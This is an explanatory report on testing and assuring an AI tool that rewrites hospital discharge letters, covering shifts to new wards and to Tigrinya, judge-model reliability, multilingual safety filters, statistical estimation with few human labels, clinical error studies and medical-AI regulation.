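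| Lin and colleagues' method | a new mix of inputs, minus an unknown gap in coverage | a batch of unlabelled inputs |
| Wang and colleagues' methods with known groups | new proportions of those groups | unlabelled inputs, and a classifier that estimates the proportions correctly |
| Highest threshold over all settings, from Doula and Mühlhäuser | a switch between settings on the list | test cases run under every setting |

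None of these guarantees holds after a concept shift, such as new guidance that requires a warning for a pair of drugs, because the old labels are then wrong and reweighting doesn't correct them. The guarantees also don't cover kinds of input that were missing from the calibration data. For the move to Tigrinya, a classifier could perfectly separate the new letters from the English ones, so the two sets don't overlap and reweighting can't help.

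Stronger guarantees without new labels require stronger assumptions. A hospital that opens the tool to another English-speaking ward can first reweight its old results, which takes little effort, and stop there if the estimated failure rate is already too high. If the estimate looks good, clinicians should still read a random sample of letters from the new ward. If they find no failures in 300 letters, that supports a claim that the ward's failure rate is at most 1%, regardless of the old results. If the hospital can't find enough readers for 300 letters, it may be able to combine fewer human labels with many automatic ones.

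## What changes when a language or setting has little data?

When the hospital moves its tool to Tigrinya, the model that writes the letters and the evaluator that checks them both become less reliable, because both were trained mostly on other languages. They can also make the same mistakes. If both misinterpret a Tigrinya word in the same way, the evaluator will pass the incorrect letter.

In *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025) had models label 900 Tigrinya YouTube comments, half of them abusive. GPT-4o, given no examples, was right 71.5% of the time. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, labelled 96.9% of the comments abusive. The best result, 86.7%, came from TiRoBERTa, a model with only 125 million parameters trained only on Tigrinya text. But it needed about 12,000 labelled comments, and the hospital has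 no comparable set of labelled discharge letters. Newer general models probably do better than GPT-4o.

Small models are a particular concern because a hospital that keeps patient data on its own computers may have no alternative. In *LLM Probe*, Teklehaymanot, Gebremariam and Nejdl (2026) asked open models with up to 10 billion parameters to match English words with Tigrinya ones. The models often found a sensible match but didn't return it in the requested format. Judges can fail in a similar way. In Amharic, which shares Tigrinya's script, all three judges in *ADAGE* (2026) failed to return a valid rating for 7.7% of the items.

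### Getting the model to write in the right language

The most basic control here is over the output language. In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested it in 32 languages. They machine-translated 70 open-ended questions and had native speakers correct the translations. Two models with 8 billion parameters then had to answer every question in a given target language, whichever of the 32 languages it was asked in, so each model gave 2,240 answers per target language.

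Language control is the share of answers that a language-identification program assigns to the target language. For relevance, a judge model, Qwen-3-8B, gives 0 to an unrelated or garbled answer, 1 to a partial one and 2 to a good one, and the benchmark divides the average by 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × control × relevance / (control + relevance)

With 90% control and 30% relevance, the score is 45%. A method that did nothing would still score about 6%, because one question in 32 is already in the target language. Relevance is also a loose test of meaning, since a discharge letter could lose a warning and still count as relevant.

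| Method | How it sets the language | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Aya-Expanse-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | adds the difference between two languages' average activations | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| LAPE | switches on neurons that respond mainly to the target language | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Prompt in English | "Respond in German" | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Prompt in the target language | "Antworte auf Deutsch" | 67.3 | 88.9 |
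| Probe | adds the direction a linear classifier uses to recognise the language | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| DiffMean on a sparse autoencoder | adds the difference in a re-encoded version of the activations | 42.3 | not tested |
| LDA | adds the direction that best separates the language from others | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| PCA | uses the directions in which the language's activations vary most | 15.1 | 7.1 |

DiffMean beat all the other methods only on the Llama average, although the paper concludes that it does so consistently. On Aya, a model trained to be multilingual, a plain prompt did best. The comparison also somewhat favours steering, because the researchers reported each steering method at its best layer and strength but did not tune the prompts.

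The ranking changes again for languages with little data. The next table shows the published scores averaged by resource level, on a common scale where 5 means the most data. It leaves out Norwegian, which the paper puts at level 1 even though Norwegian has far more text than Tibetan.

| Level | Languages | DiffMean, Llama | English prompt, Llama | DiffMean, Aya | English prompt, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
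| 5 | 7, including English and Arabic | 93 | 56 | 95 | 97 |
| 4 | 12, including Hindi and Turkish | 92 | 61 | 96 | 98 |
| 3 | 8, including Thai and Kazakh | 84 | 73 | 77 | 90 |
| 2 | Georgian, Maltese and Swahili | 33 | 78 | 41 | 67 |
| 1 | Tibetan | 9 | 34 | 17 | 8 |

At level 2, steering performs much worse on both models, and prompting works far better. That row has only three languages, but the drop is very large. The models probably represent these languages too poorly for the vectors to have much effect. A shortage of text for computing the vectors is a less likely cause, since DiffMean used 10 million tokens for each language. The four other languages in SteerScope (Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish) are all at level 4 or 5, so its encouraging results don't cover level 2.

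With prompting, answers can be in the right language but still score poorly for relevance. With the English prompt, Aya wrote in Swahili 99% of the time, but its relevance score was 48%. For Georgian, the figures were 98% and 37%. Either the answers were bad or the small judge couldn't evaluate them properly, and the scores alone don't show which. A hospital that measured only the output language would think its control was nearly perfect.

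The language of the instruction can also affect which language a model answers in. Aya answered in Maltese, a Semitic language like Tigrinya, 93.5% of the time when the instruction was in English and 11.9% of the time when it was in Maltese. The hospital should therefore try an English instruction first. It will have to run its own test, because the benchmark doesn't include Tigrinya or any other language written in the Ge'ez script.

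### Other instructions

Evidence on other kinds of instruction is thinner. *IFMTBench* (2026) gave models the same translation tasks with the requirements written in seven languages. The average model's instruction-following score differed by about 0.05 between its best and worst instruction language, and the gap was much smaller for large models. *XIFBench* (2025), which includes Hindi and Swahili, found notable differences between languages with more and less data. These differences depended on the kind of requirement and on how complex or culturally specific the instruction was.

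One way around the problem is to do as much as possible in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that with 8-billion-parameter models, going through an English translation worked better for low-resource languages than making the model answer directly. The hospital could simplify each letter in English, check that version, and only then translate it. The translation would still need checking, but clinicians would know whether a missing warning was lost during simplification or translation.

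### Judge models in other languages

Automated judges' agreement with people varies widely by language and task. Recognising a refusal is a fairly easy task, and the three judges in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) usually matched human annotators more than 85% of the time, though they did worse in Igbo.

*HealMed* (2026) compared a judge with medical experts on 45 answers per language, using five-point scales. The judge's score was within one point of the expert's 95.6% of the time in Thai, 88.9% in Chinese and 64.4% in Japanese. Japanese has more data than Thai, so knowing how much data a language has is a poor substitute for checking the judge in that language.

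Even within one language, a model judge can agree closely with a human on one criterion and very little on another. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with a human annotator on 1,238 answers. The weighted kappa was 0.83 on one criterion but about 0.1 on two others, where Gemini's average scores were roughly ten times the human's. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.2 mostly gave lower scores than native speakers of ten African languages did.

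Running the judge again won't reveal this kind of error. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a judge mark problem passages in stories written for African communities. Repeated runs agreed well with each other (F1 of 0.68 to 0.82) but rarely matched the passages people had marked exactly (F1 of 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in Xhosa). Adding judges may not help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found in an English test that nine judges' errors overlapped so much that the panel did not meaningfully beat its best member.

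Other studies test whether an LLM judge rates the same content consistently across languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges parallel versions of correct answers in 25 languages. The average Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was only about 0.3, and consistency was worst in low-resource languages. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports 0.20 to 0.55 for its basic judge on six datasets.

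These kappas make the judges look less consistent across languages than they are. On one test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers, so its verdicts in any two languages must have matched at least 95% of the time on average. Its kappa was still only 0.14, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and chance accounts for almost all the agreement when nearly every verdict is "correct".

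Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had six models write customer-support conversations from the same settings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, and GPT-5-mini scored the conversations. The models' ranking on grammar stayed much the same across languages, but the paper reports correlations near zero for coherence. The coherence result is puzzling because the models' average coherence scores in the paper rank them in nearly the same order in all three languages.

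Their test of control is more convincing. The judge had to identify from each conversation which settings the model had received. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.62 in Estonian and 0.36 in Hungarian, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.36 in Estonian and 0.59 in Hungarian. If the judge was right, anyone choosing a model on the Estonian scores would have picked the wrong one for Hungarian. But the judge may have made errors, and the design can't fully separate those from real differences in the text.

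Researchers often don't check judge models against people in low-resource languages, where they most need to. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judge models in languages other than English. Twenty-three compared the judge with people or trusted labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Eight made no such comparison, and three of those eight used the judge on text in low-resource languages.

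### Safety filters

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between filters' performance in English and in African languages. Models turned questions written by 155 experts in six African countries into safety policies and conversations, and both were translated into ten African languages. The filters had to decide whether the chatbot's replies broke the policy. The table gives F1 scores for some of the 15 filter models tested.

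| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general model) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard, 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

The first four models in the table lost 12 to 17 points when only the conversation was in an African language, and 18 to 43 points when the policy was in one as well. PolyGuard's score did not drop, but only because it was already low in English. Keeping the policy in English helped most of these models, which fits the results for instructions in *CLaS-Bench*. Translation errors in the test itself may account for some of the loss.

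Training a filter on the languages concerned can apparently close most of the gap with English. *IndicGuard* (2026), a filter trained for English and ten Indian languages, had an average F1 of 0.88 in the Indian languages and 0.89 in English. Developers mostly make the training data by translating English safety data, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Safeguards are often easier to get past in low-resource languages, though *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that they were harder to get past in those languages for 22 of 61 model configurations.

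### Translating an English test set

The usual shortcut is to translate an existing English test set. Each case then has the same content in both languages, so the hospital can compare results for each letter, and gross failures such as a missing medicine or the wrong output language will show up. For the translation step alone, *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) provides 4,000 matched sentences, 800 of them about health.

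The translation can go wrong, however, and removing bad translations changes the test. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded every item whose policy or conversation fell below a quality threshold. That left 98 of 388 test items in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja, and they dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka. The remaining items are those that machines translate well, and models probably handle them well too.

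Even a good translation from English carries over only the distinctions that English makes. In Tigrinya, "your house" is *betka* to a man and *betki* to a woman. A letter written in English doesn't show which form is right, so a test built from it may never check whether the right form is used. Gaim and Park cite an evaluation in which 80% of machine-translated sentences showed gender bias.

Translated letters also won't reflect how people actually write Tigrinya. About 64% of the Tigrinya comments that Gaim, Song and colleagues collected were in Latin script, with improvised spellings. This matters little for letters the hospital writes, but a great deal if patients can send questions back. The translations will also lack dialects and local topics, such as a common remedy that interacts with a prescribed drug.

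Some requirements make no sense after translation. IFEval includes rules about capital letters, which Ge'ez doesn't have. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) therefore adapted IFEval to 30 languages instead of just translating it.

The reading-grade formula is worse, because it still produces a number for Tigrinya, even if that number is misleading. The health sentences in the Tigrinya translation set average 15.2 words in English and 14.4 in Tigrinya. At 1.4 syllables per word, the English sentences get a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6.9. Tigrinya packs person, gender and tense into single words (*säbärä* means "he broke"), so its words may be longer. If they average three syllables, the same content gets grade 25.4. The hospital would do better to ask a few Tigrinya speakers to read a letter and say which pills they should take and when.

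### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference estimates a failure rate from both human and automatic labels. Suppose the hospital runs the Tigrinya tool on 3,300 old letters without sending any of the results. Clinicians who read Tigrinya check 300 of them, chosen at random, and a judge model checks all 3,300. The estimate is

clinicians' failure rate on the 300 + λ × (judge's flag rate on the other 3,000 − judge's flag rate on the 300)

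where λ sets how much the judge counts. If the judge flags more of the other letters than of the 300, the 300 were probably a slightly easy sample, and the estimate goes up.

A biased judge doesn't shift the estimate on average, because its bias appears in both flag rates and cancels out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this holds for any fixed λ. Unlike the correction for sensitivity and specificity, the method doesn't rely on error rates measured in English. But the 300 letters must be a random sample of the same Tigrinya letters.

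Suppose the clinicians find a fault they would correct in 30 of the 300 letters, or 10%. The judge flags 36 of the same 300, or 12%, and 14% of the remaining letters. How much these flags help depends on which letters the judge flagged.

| Judge | Faulty letters flagged | Good letters flagged | Correlation with clinicians | Best λ | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0 | 10.0% | ±3.4 points |
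| Good | 27 of 30 | 9 of 270 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 11.3% | ±2.2 points |
| Poor | 12 of 30 | 24 of 270 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 10.5% | ±3.3 points |

The poor judge reads 3,300 letters and narrows the margin by a tenth of a point. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives the general rule: with unlimited automatic labels, a judge whose correlation with people is ρ multiplies the value of the human labels by

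1 / (1 − ρ²)

300 labels are worth 833 with the good judge and 327 with the poor one. With only 3,000 extra letters, they are worth about 717 and 324.

If the hospital set λ to 1, the poor judge would widen the margin to ±4.4 points, which is worse than using no judge. *PPI++* (2023) shows how to tune λ from the data so that, in large samples, the estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone.

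Prediction-powered inference can also make use of a judge that does poorly on ordinary measures of agreement. On one criterion in the Igbo study, Gemini matched the human score exactly only 22% of the time, because it usually scored too high. But the rank correlation was 0.88, so it put the answers in nearly the right order. The method corrects the constant upward bias and keeps the ranking information. On the two criteria where the correlation was below 0.3, using the judge would have saved almost no human scoring.

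None of this helps with claims about rare failures. If the clinicians find no dropped warnings in 300 letters, the judge's flags have no failures to correlate with, and the hospital has only the 3/n upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Even with a few failures, the margin of error is doubtful because the usual approximation gets worse in small samples, according to *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

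### What a small budget can support

A bilingual clinician should first read 30 letters. If one letter in ten has a serious fault, there is only a 4% chance that all 30 will look fine. The reading would take about a day, at a guess of 15 minutes per letter, and may reveal faults serious enough to end the project before much is spent on it.

If the letters look good, the clinicians can then consider whether to use a judge. Chung and Freienthal suggest testing it against about 100 expert labels in the target language. That is enough to identify a very poor judge, but if ten of the 100 letters are faulty and the judge flags eight of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The clinicians can estimate sensitivity better by deleting warnings from good letters and counting how many deletions the judge flags, though real omissions may be harder to detect. A second clinician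 should also read some of the letters, because readers may disagree. In the Estonian part of that study, native speakers' agreement on coherence had a kappa of only 0.39.

Reading a full sample of 300 letters would take about 75 hours, and checking the hospital's target of one failure in a thousand would take ten times as long. Few hospitals are likely to find enough readers, and in a small language community that many letters may not exist.

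Low volume also makes it practical to have a person read every letter before it goes out. If the hospital sends 20 Tigrinya letters a month, a bilingual clinician can read them all in about five hours. Collecting 300 real letters for a validation study would take 15 months. Until the volume grows, reading every letter is both cheaper and safer than trying to prove that the letters don't need review.

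If no qualified reader is available, the hospital shouldn't send Tigrinya letters that software has composed freely, even if the automatic scores look good. It could instead have a professional translate a fixed set of sentences about common medicines and warnings, let software select from them using the patient's medicine list, and leave everything else to an interpreter.

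## What have studies of medical text shown, and what do regulators require?

The hospital can draw on several years of clinical studies for letters in English. In nearly all of them, a language model made medical text much easier to read, but clinicians who checked the new text found errors. Few researchers tested whether their results held at a second hospital.

### Radiology reports

The largest body of evidence concerns the reports that radiologists write for other doctors. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies with 12,922 rewritten reports. The average reading grade of CT reports fell from 13.4 to 7.3, and X-ray and MRI reports reached about the same level. This is a large improvement, but it still misses the target of grade 6.

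Thirteen of the studies counted errors of any kind, and the pooled rate was 7.2%. Only two reported clinically significant errors separately, finding them in 38 of 4,037 reports, or 0.9%. At that rate, about 45 of NYU's 5,025 discharge letters in a month would contain a clinically significant error. The rate is nine times the hospital's hypothetical limit of one in a thousand.

Results may well be worse for discharge letters than for radiology reports, because a radiology report usually covers one examination, while the NYU summaries covered a whole hospital stay. But the 18% of NYU reviews that raised a possible safety concern can't be compared directly with the 0.9%, because a possible concern is a looser standard than a clinically significant error.

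On a five-point scale, clinicians gave the rewritten radiology reports 4.45 for accuracy but only 3.79 for having no potential for harm.

Simplifying a text can make it shorter or longer. The NYU summaries were less than a quarter as long as the originals, but radiology reports often grew because the models added definitions and explanations. Shortening probably leads to more omissions, while added explanations leave more room for false information.

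### Discharge summaries and consent forms

Of the 46 NYU reviews that found an inaccuracy, Zaretsky and colleagues attributed 24 to omissions and four to invented information. The other 18 included subtler errors. One rewritten summary said that doctors "gave water pills for heart problems", which could make a patient think their heart had failed. The patient was only resuming their usual medicines.

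Zaretsky and colleagues are less concerned about omitted information than invented information, because patients can also see the original summary. But a patient who needs a letter at a sixth-grade reading level is unlikely to find an omitted warning in an original written at an eleventh-grade level.

Simplifying text one segment at a time is a fairly easy change that may reduce omissions. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* had GPT-4o rewrite 20 German cardiology summaries, either whole or in segments. Twelve medical experts supplied 60 ratings for each approach. They agreed that the result was complete in 78% of ratings for whole summaries and 92% for segmented ones. Agreement that the text was correct fell from 85% to 80%, a difference of only three ratings. Even with segments, the experts did not agree that the text was harmless in 12% of ratings.

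Newer models still hallucinate. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent*, DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote consent information for 70 rheumatology patients in Beijing. Three rheumatologists, who did not know the source of each text, gave the model's versions a median quality score of 60 and the physicians' versions 50. But the hallucination rate was 27.1% for the model and zero for the physicians. The model worked from case data instead of rewriting a finished text, which makes hallucination more likely, so the hospital should not expect the same rate. Still, the result shows that a text can score well overall and contain false statements.

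### One prompt at seven hospitals

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, came closest to testing whether control holds across hospitals. They gave GPT-4o the liver surgery consent form from each of seven South Korean hospitals, using the same prompt each time. The prompt asked for text that a seventh-grade pupil could easily follow, with all essential information kept. Liver surgeons then rated the original and rewritten forms without knowing which was which.

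The table shows each form's score on KReaD, a Korean reading index on which lower scores mean easier text. It also shows the surgeons' rating of how well the form described the risks, with higher ratings being better.

| Hospital | KReaD before | KReaD after | Risk rating before | Risk rating after | Change in risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1754 | 1244 | 2.50 | 1.85 | −0.65 |
| B | 1754 | 1360 | 2.15 | 1.85 | −0.30 |
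| C | 1746 | 1336 | 2.85 | 2.50 | −0.35 |
| D | 1817 | 1370 | 2.85 | 1.80 | −1.05 |
| E | 1772 | 1397 | 1.70 | 1.50 | −0.20 |
| F | 1811 | 1261 | 2.15 | 1.80 | −0.35 |
| G | 1785 | 1381 | 1.85 | 2.15 | +0.30 |

Every form became easier to read, by a fairly similar amount. The risk ratings fell at six hospitals and rose at one, hospital G, and the size of the change varied a lot. A team that had tested only hospital G would have concluded that simplification improved the description of risks.

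The ratings are noisy, since some forms had only two surgeons rating them. The average fall of 0.37 was statistically significant in a model that allowed for differences between hospitals and raters (p = 0.01), but not in a simple paired test (p = 0.06). Forms that started with better risk descriptions tended to lose more, though some of that is probably regression to the mean. The surgeons also found the new forms less professional, so they may have marked down the plain style as well as the content.

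However, while the model generally kept the list of possible complications, it often dropped how severe they could be and how doctors would manage them. A patient would still see liver failure named as a risk but learn less about what it meant. A program that checked only whether each complication appeared would have missed these omissions.

Tests like this are rare. Alabed and colleagues describe most of the 38 studies they reviewed as small and confined to one centre, and none evaluated a tool in real-world use. Twenty-nine produced English text, and only one covered as many as five languages, including Swahili. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* drew on a network of five London hospitals, but its test set had nine cases, and the system wrote summaries in clinical language instead of plain-language letters.

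Evidence about model updates is also indirect. Alabed and colleagues report that clinicians rated GPT-4's radiology reports 4.77 out of 5 for accuracy and GPT-3.5's 4.09, but the two models were mostly rated in different studies, on different reports. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, found that whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was better at hitting a requested reading grade depended on the grade. An update could therefore make the hospital's letters more accurate but move them further from the requested grade, so the developers would have to retest both accuracy and reading level.

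### What human review catches

The usual answer to these errors is to have a clinician check every text before the patient sees it. There is little direct evidence on how well this works for plain-language rewrites. The best figure comes from a related task, checking notes typed by speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

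If the hospital's nurse caught the same share of serious errors, and 0.9% of letters had one, about 0.11% of letters would reach patients with a serious error, just over the limit of one in a thousand.

The nurse would probably do worse than that, because a missing warning leaves nothing to notice, while speech-recognition errors often leave a strange word on the page. *For the record* makes the same point about omissions. Omissions are also common. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' records, and the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than inventions. If the nurse caught only half of the serious errors, 0.45% of letters would still go out with one, or about 23 a month at NYU's volume.

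Some errors read naturally, so readers will notice them only if they compare the summary with the patient's record. For example, one of those AI summaries described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record listed it as "moderate".

The nurse therefore has to read both documents, which takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that speed, editing 5,025 letters a month would take about 377 hours, more than two full-time jobs. Alabed and colleagues think the extra work may make clinician review impractical in most radiology settings.

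Reviewers also miss errors. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* cites earlier findings that physicians do not reliably detect or correct every transcription error, and warns that reading many automatic notes may lead to fatigue and incomplete review. A better tool could make this worse, because a nurse who finds only one serious error in several hundred letters may become less attentive.

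The hospital can make the nurse's check easier with a program that lists every medicine and warning from the original beside the new letter. She then ticks off items instead of looking for gaps, though the list has to be complete. The hospital can also test her, as it would a judge model, by mixing letters with deleted warnings into her queue, as long as someone removes those letters before they reach patients. Without such a test, the hospital doesn't know how often she misses an error.

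### Whether patients understand more

Neither a lower reading grade nor an expert's rating proves that patients understand a letter. The NYU summaries' scores on a standard understandability scale rose from 13% to 81%, but the two physicians who rated them were on the research team.

*Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding more directly, in 48 people trained to act as patients. Each read an ordinary German discharge letter and a GPT-4 version of it, in random order, and answered open questions with the text still in front of them. Physicians had listed 24 safety-related points for each of the three cases, such as a change of medicine or a warning symptom.

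| Result for each safety point | Ordinary letter | GPT-4 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully stated | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Partly stated | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Missed | 34.8% | 24.3% |

The gain was largest for medicines, where the share of points fully stated rose from 50.8% to 66.9%. Even so, readers of the GPT-4 letters missed about a quarter of the points. Real patients might miss more because they are ill and often tired, and because most of the actors whose education was recorded had a university degree.

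The comparison also leaves out five of the 72 safety points, which GPT-4 dropped when it rewrote the letters. Holderried and colleagues excluded those five from the results for both versions. This isolates the effect of the wording but doesn't count the information patients would lose through the omissions. If the five points counted as missed for the GPT-4 letters, and readers of the ordinary letters had missed them at the usual rate, the share missed would be about 29.5% for the GPT-4 letters and 34.8% for the ordinary ones. The advantage of the GPT-4 letters would shrink from 10.5 percentage points to about five.

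*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* found better understanding with the AI letter. In its first study, of 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 with the AI letter and 2 with the traditional one. In the second, of 791 medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 and 3. Neither study assigned people to letters at random.

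The evidence is weaker for surgical consent. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, describes several studies that produced shorter or more readable consent forms, but none showed that patients understood more, made better decisions or were safer.

How people behave after reading a plain-language letter remains largely unknown. The studies by Holderried and colleagues and the Italian team did not track whether real patients took the right pills or went back to hospital. NYU Langone Health's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*, a randomised trial now listed as completed, should at least provide more evidence about understanding, because it involves real patients at discharge.

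### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its environment.

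A new ward's letters could count as part of that environment. But the article doesn't explicitly require a test on changed inputs, set a pass mark, or specify which metric suits which system. A vendor could declare how often its letters reach grade 6, measured on familiar letters, but not how often they omit a warning. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept that as "appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

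Two other articles of the Act are more relevant to what the hospital needs. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. Article 10 requires their data to reflect the setting where they intend the system to be used, which should rule out testing a hospital-wide tool only on cardiology letters.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, and a system that meets them is legally presumed to comply. Most of these standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

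Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two new start dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, which include medical devices, as the National Law Review notes

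The hospital's tool would fall under the 2028 date only if it counts as a medical device and device law requires an outside body to assess it. That depends on its intended purpose. A tool that only rewords a doctor's letter is a borderline case, while one that decides which warnings a patient needs looks much more like a device. If the tool is not a device, it probably isn't high-risk, because the health-related uses in Annex III are ones like emergency triage and access to public health services. Article 15 would then not apply, even if a missing warning could have serious consequences.

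The rules for devices may also change before they take effect. The 2026 regulation lets the European Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to products whose own safety law gives at least equal protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed revising both the medical-device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws.

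If a vendor puts a tool on the market before August 2028, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Replacing the language model would probably count as a significant change, but using the same software on letters from a new ward probably would not, even though the failure rate could rise just as much.

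### The United States and the United Kingdom

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software whose intended use makes it a medical device. Alabed and colleagues note that more than 1,000 AI-enabled radiology tools have FDA approval, but that none includes a generative language model for clinical reporting. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis for its advice, but the exemption doesn't cover advice to patients. A tool that only rewords a letter may still not be a device, so its status is as uncertain as it is in the EU.

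If the text generator is a medical device, two FDA documents matter most. Draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled device software recommends test data that represent the intended patients and conditions of use, and a plan for monitoring performance as inputs drift. This is closer to a test on changed inputs than anything in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, although FDA guidance is not binding. The other document, finalised in December 2024, covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to its software and the tests that each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works better for a planned change to a prompt than for a switch to a vendor's next language model, because nobody can describe the new model's behaviour in advance.

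The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also regulates software according to its intended purpose. In 2023 it published principles for change control plans with the FDA and Canada's regulator. NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, says that software that summarises with generative AI is likely to qualify as a medical device. The hospital's tool condenses clinical letters instead of recordings, but a similar argument could apply.

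In England, two NHS clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, also require a record of hazards and a written safety case for health software. They don't depend on device status, so they would probably cover the tool even if no device regulator regulated it.

| Rules | Would they cover the tool? | Do they ask for tests on changed inputs? |
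|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | only if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, from August 2028 | not explicitly |
| FDA guidance | only if it is a medical device | recommends representative test data and monitoring for drift |
| UK medical-device rules | only if it is a medical device | not explicitly |
| NHS clinical safety standards | probably, in England | only if the hospital or manufacturer identifies changed inputs as a hazard |

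A hospital that wants tests on each new ward or language will therefore mostly have to require them itself, for instance in its vendor contract.

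## How is the evidence assembled into an assurance case?

In England, the NHS clinical safety standards would require the hospital to write a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. An assurance case has three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "fewer than one letter in a thousand loses a warning". Evidence is a concrete fact, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, note that safety-critical industries have used assurance cases for more than fifty years.

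Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle contains a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram contains a strategy, the reasoning that divides a claim into smaller ones, and a circle refers to a piece of evidence. Solid-headed arrows connect each claim to its support, and hollow-headed arrows connect it to its context, such as the operating conditions. A hollow diamond under a claim means that the argument for it is unfinished.

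Reviewers can also add defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence against a claim, such as a letter that reached a patient without its warfarin warning. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, if the developers had already seen the test letters, the tool might still be safe, but the test would no longer be good evidence of it.

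### AMLAS and generated text

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), sets out a six-stage method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component.

1. Decide what the component must do for the whole system to be safe.
2. Turn this into requirements that developers can measure on the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
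4. Train the model and record the choices made.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers have not seen.
6. Install the model and monitor it in use.

In one AMLAS example, a self-driving car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing. The corresponding requirement for the model is that the box it draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit, which a program can check on thousands of labelled images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian-detection component for emergency braking and counts 34 separate items of evidence that the method requires.

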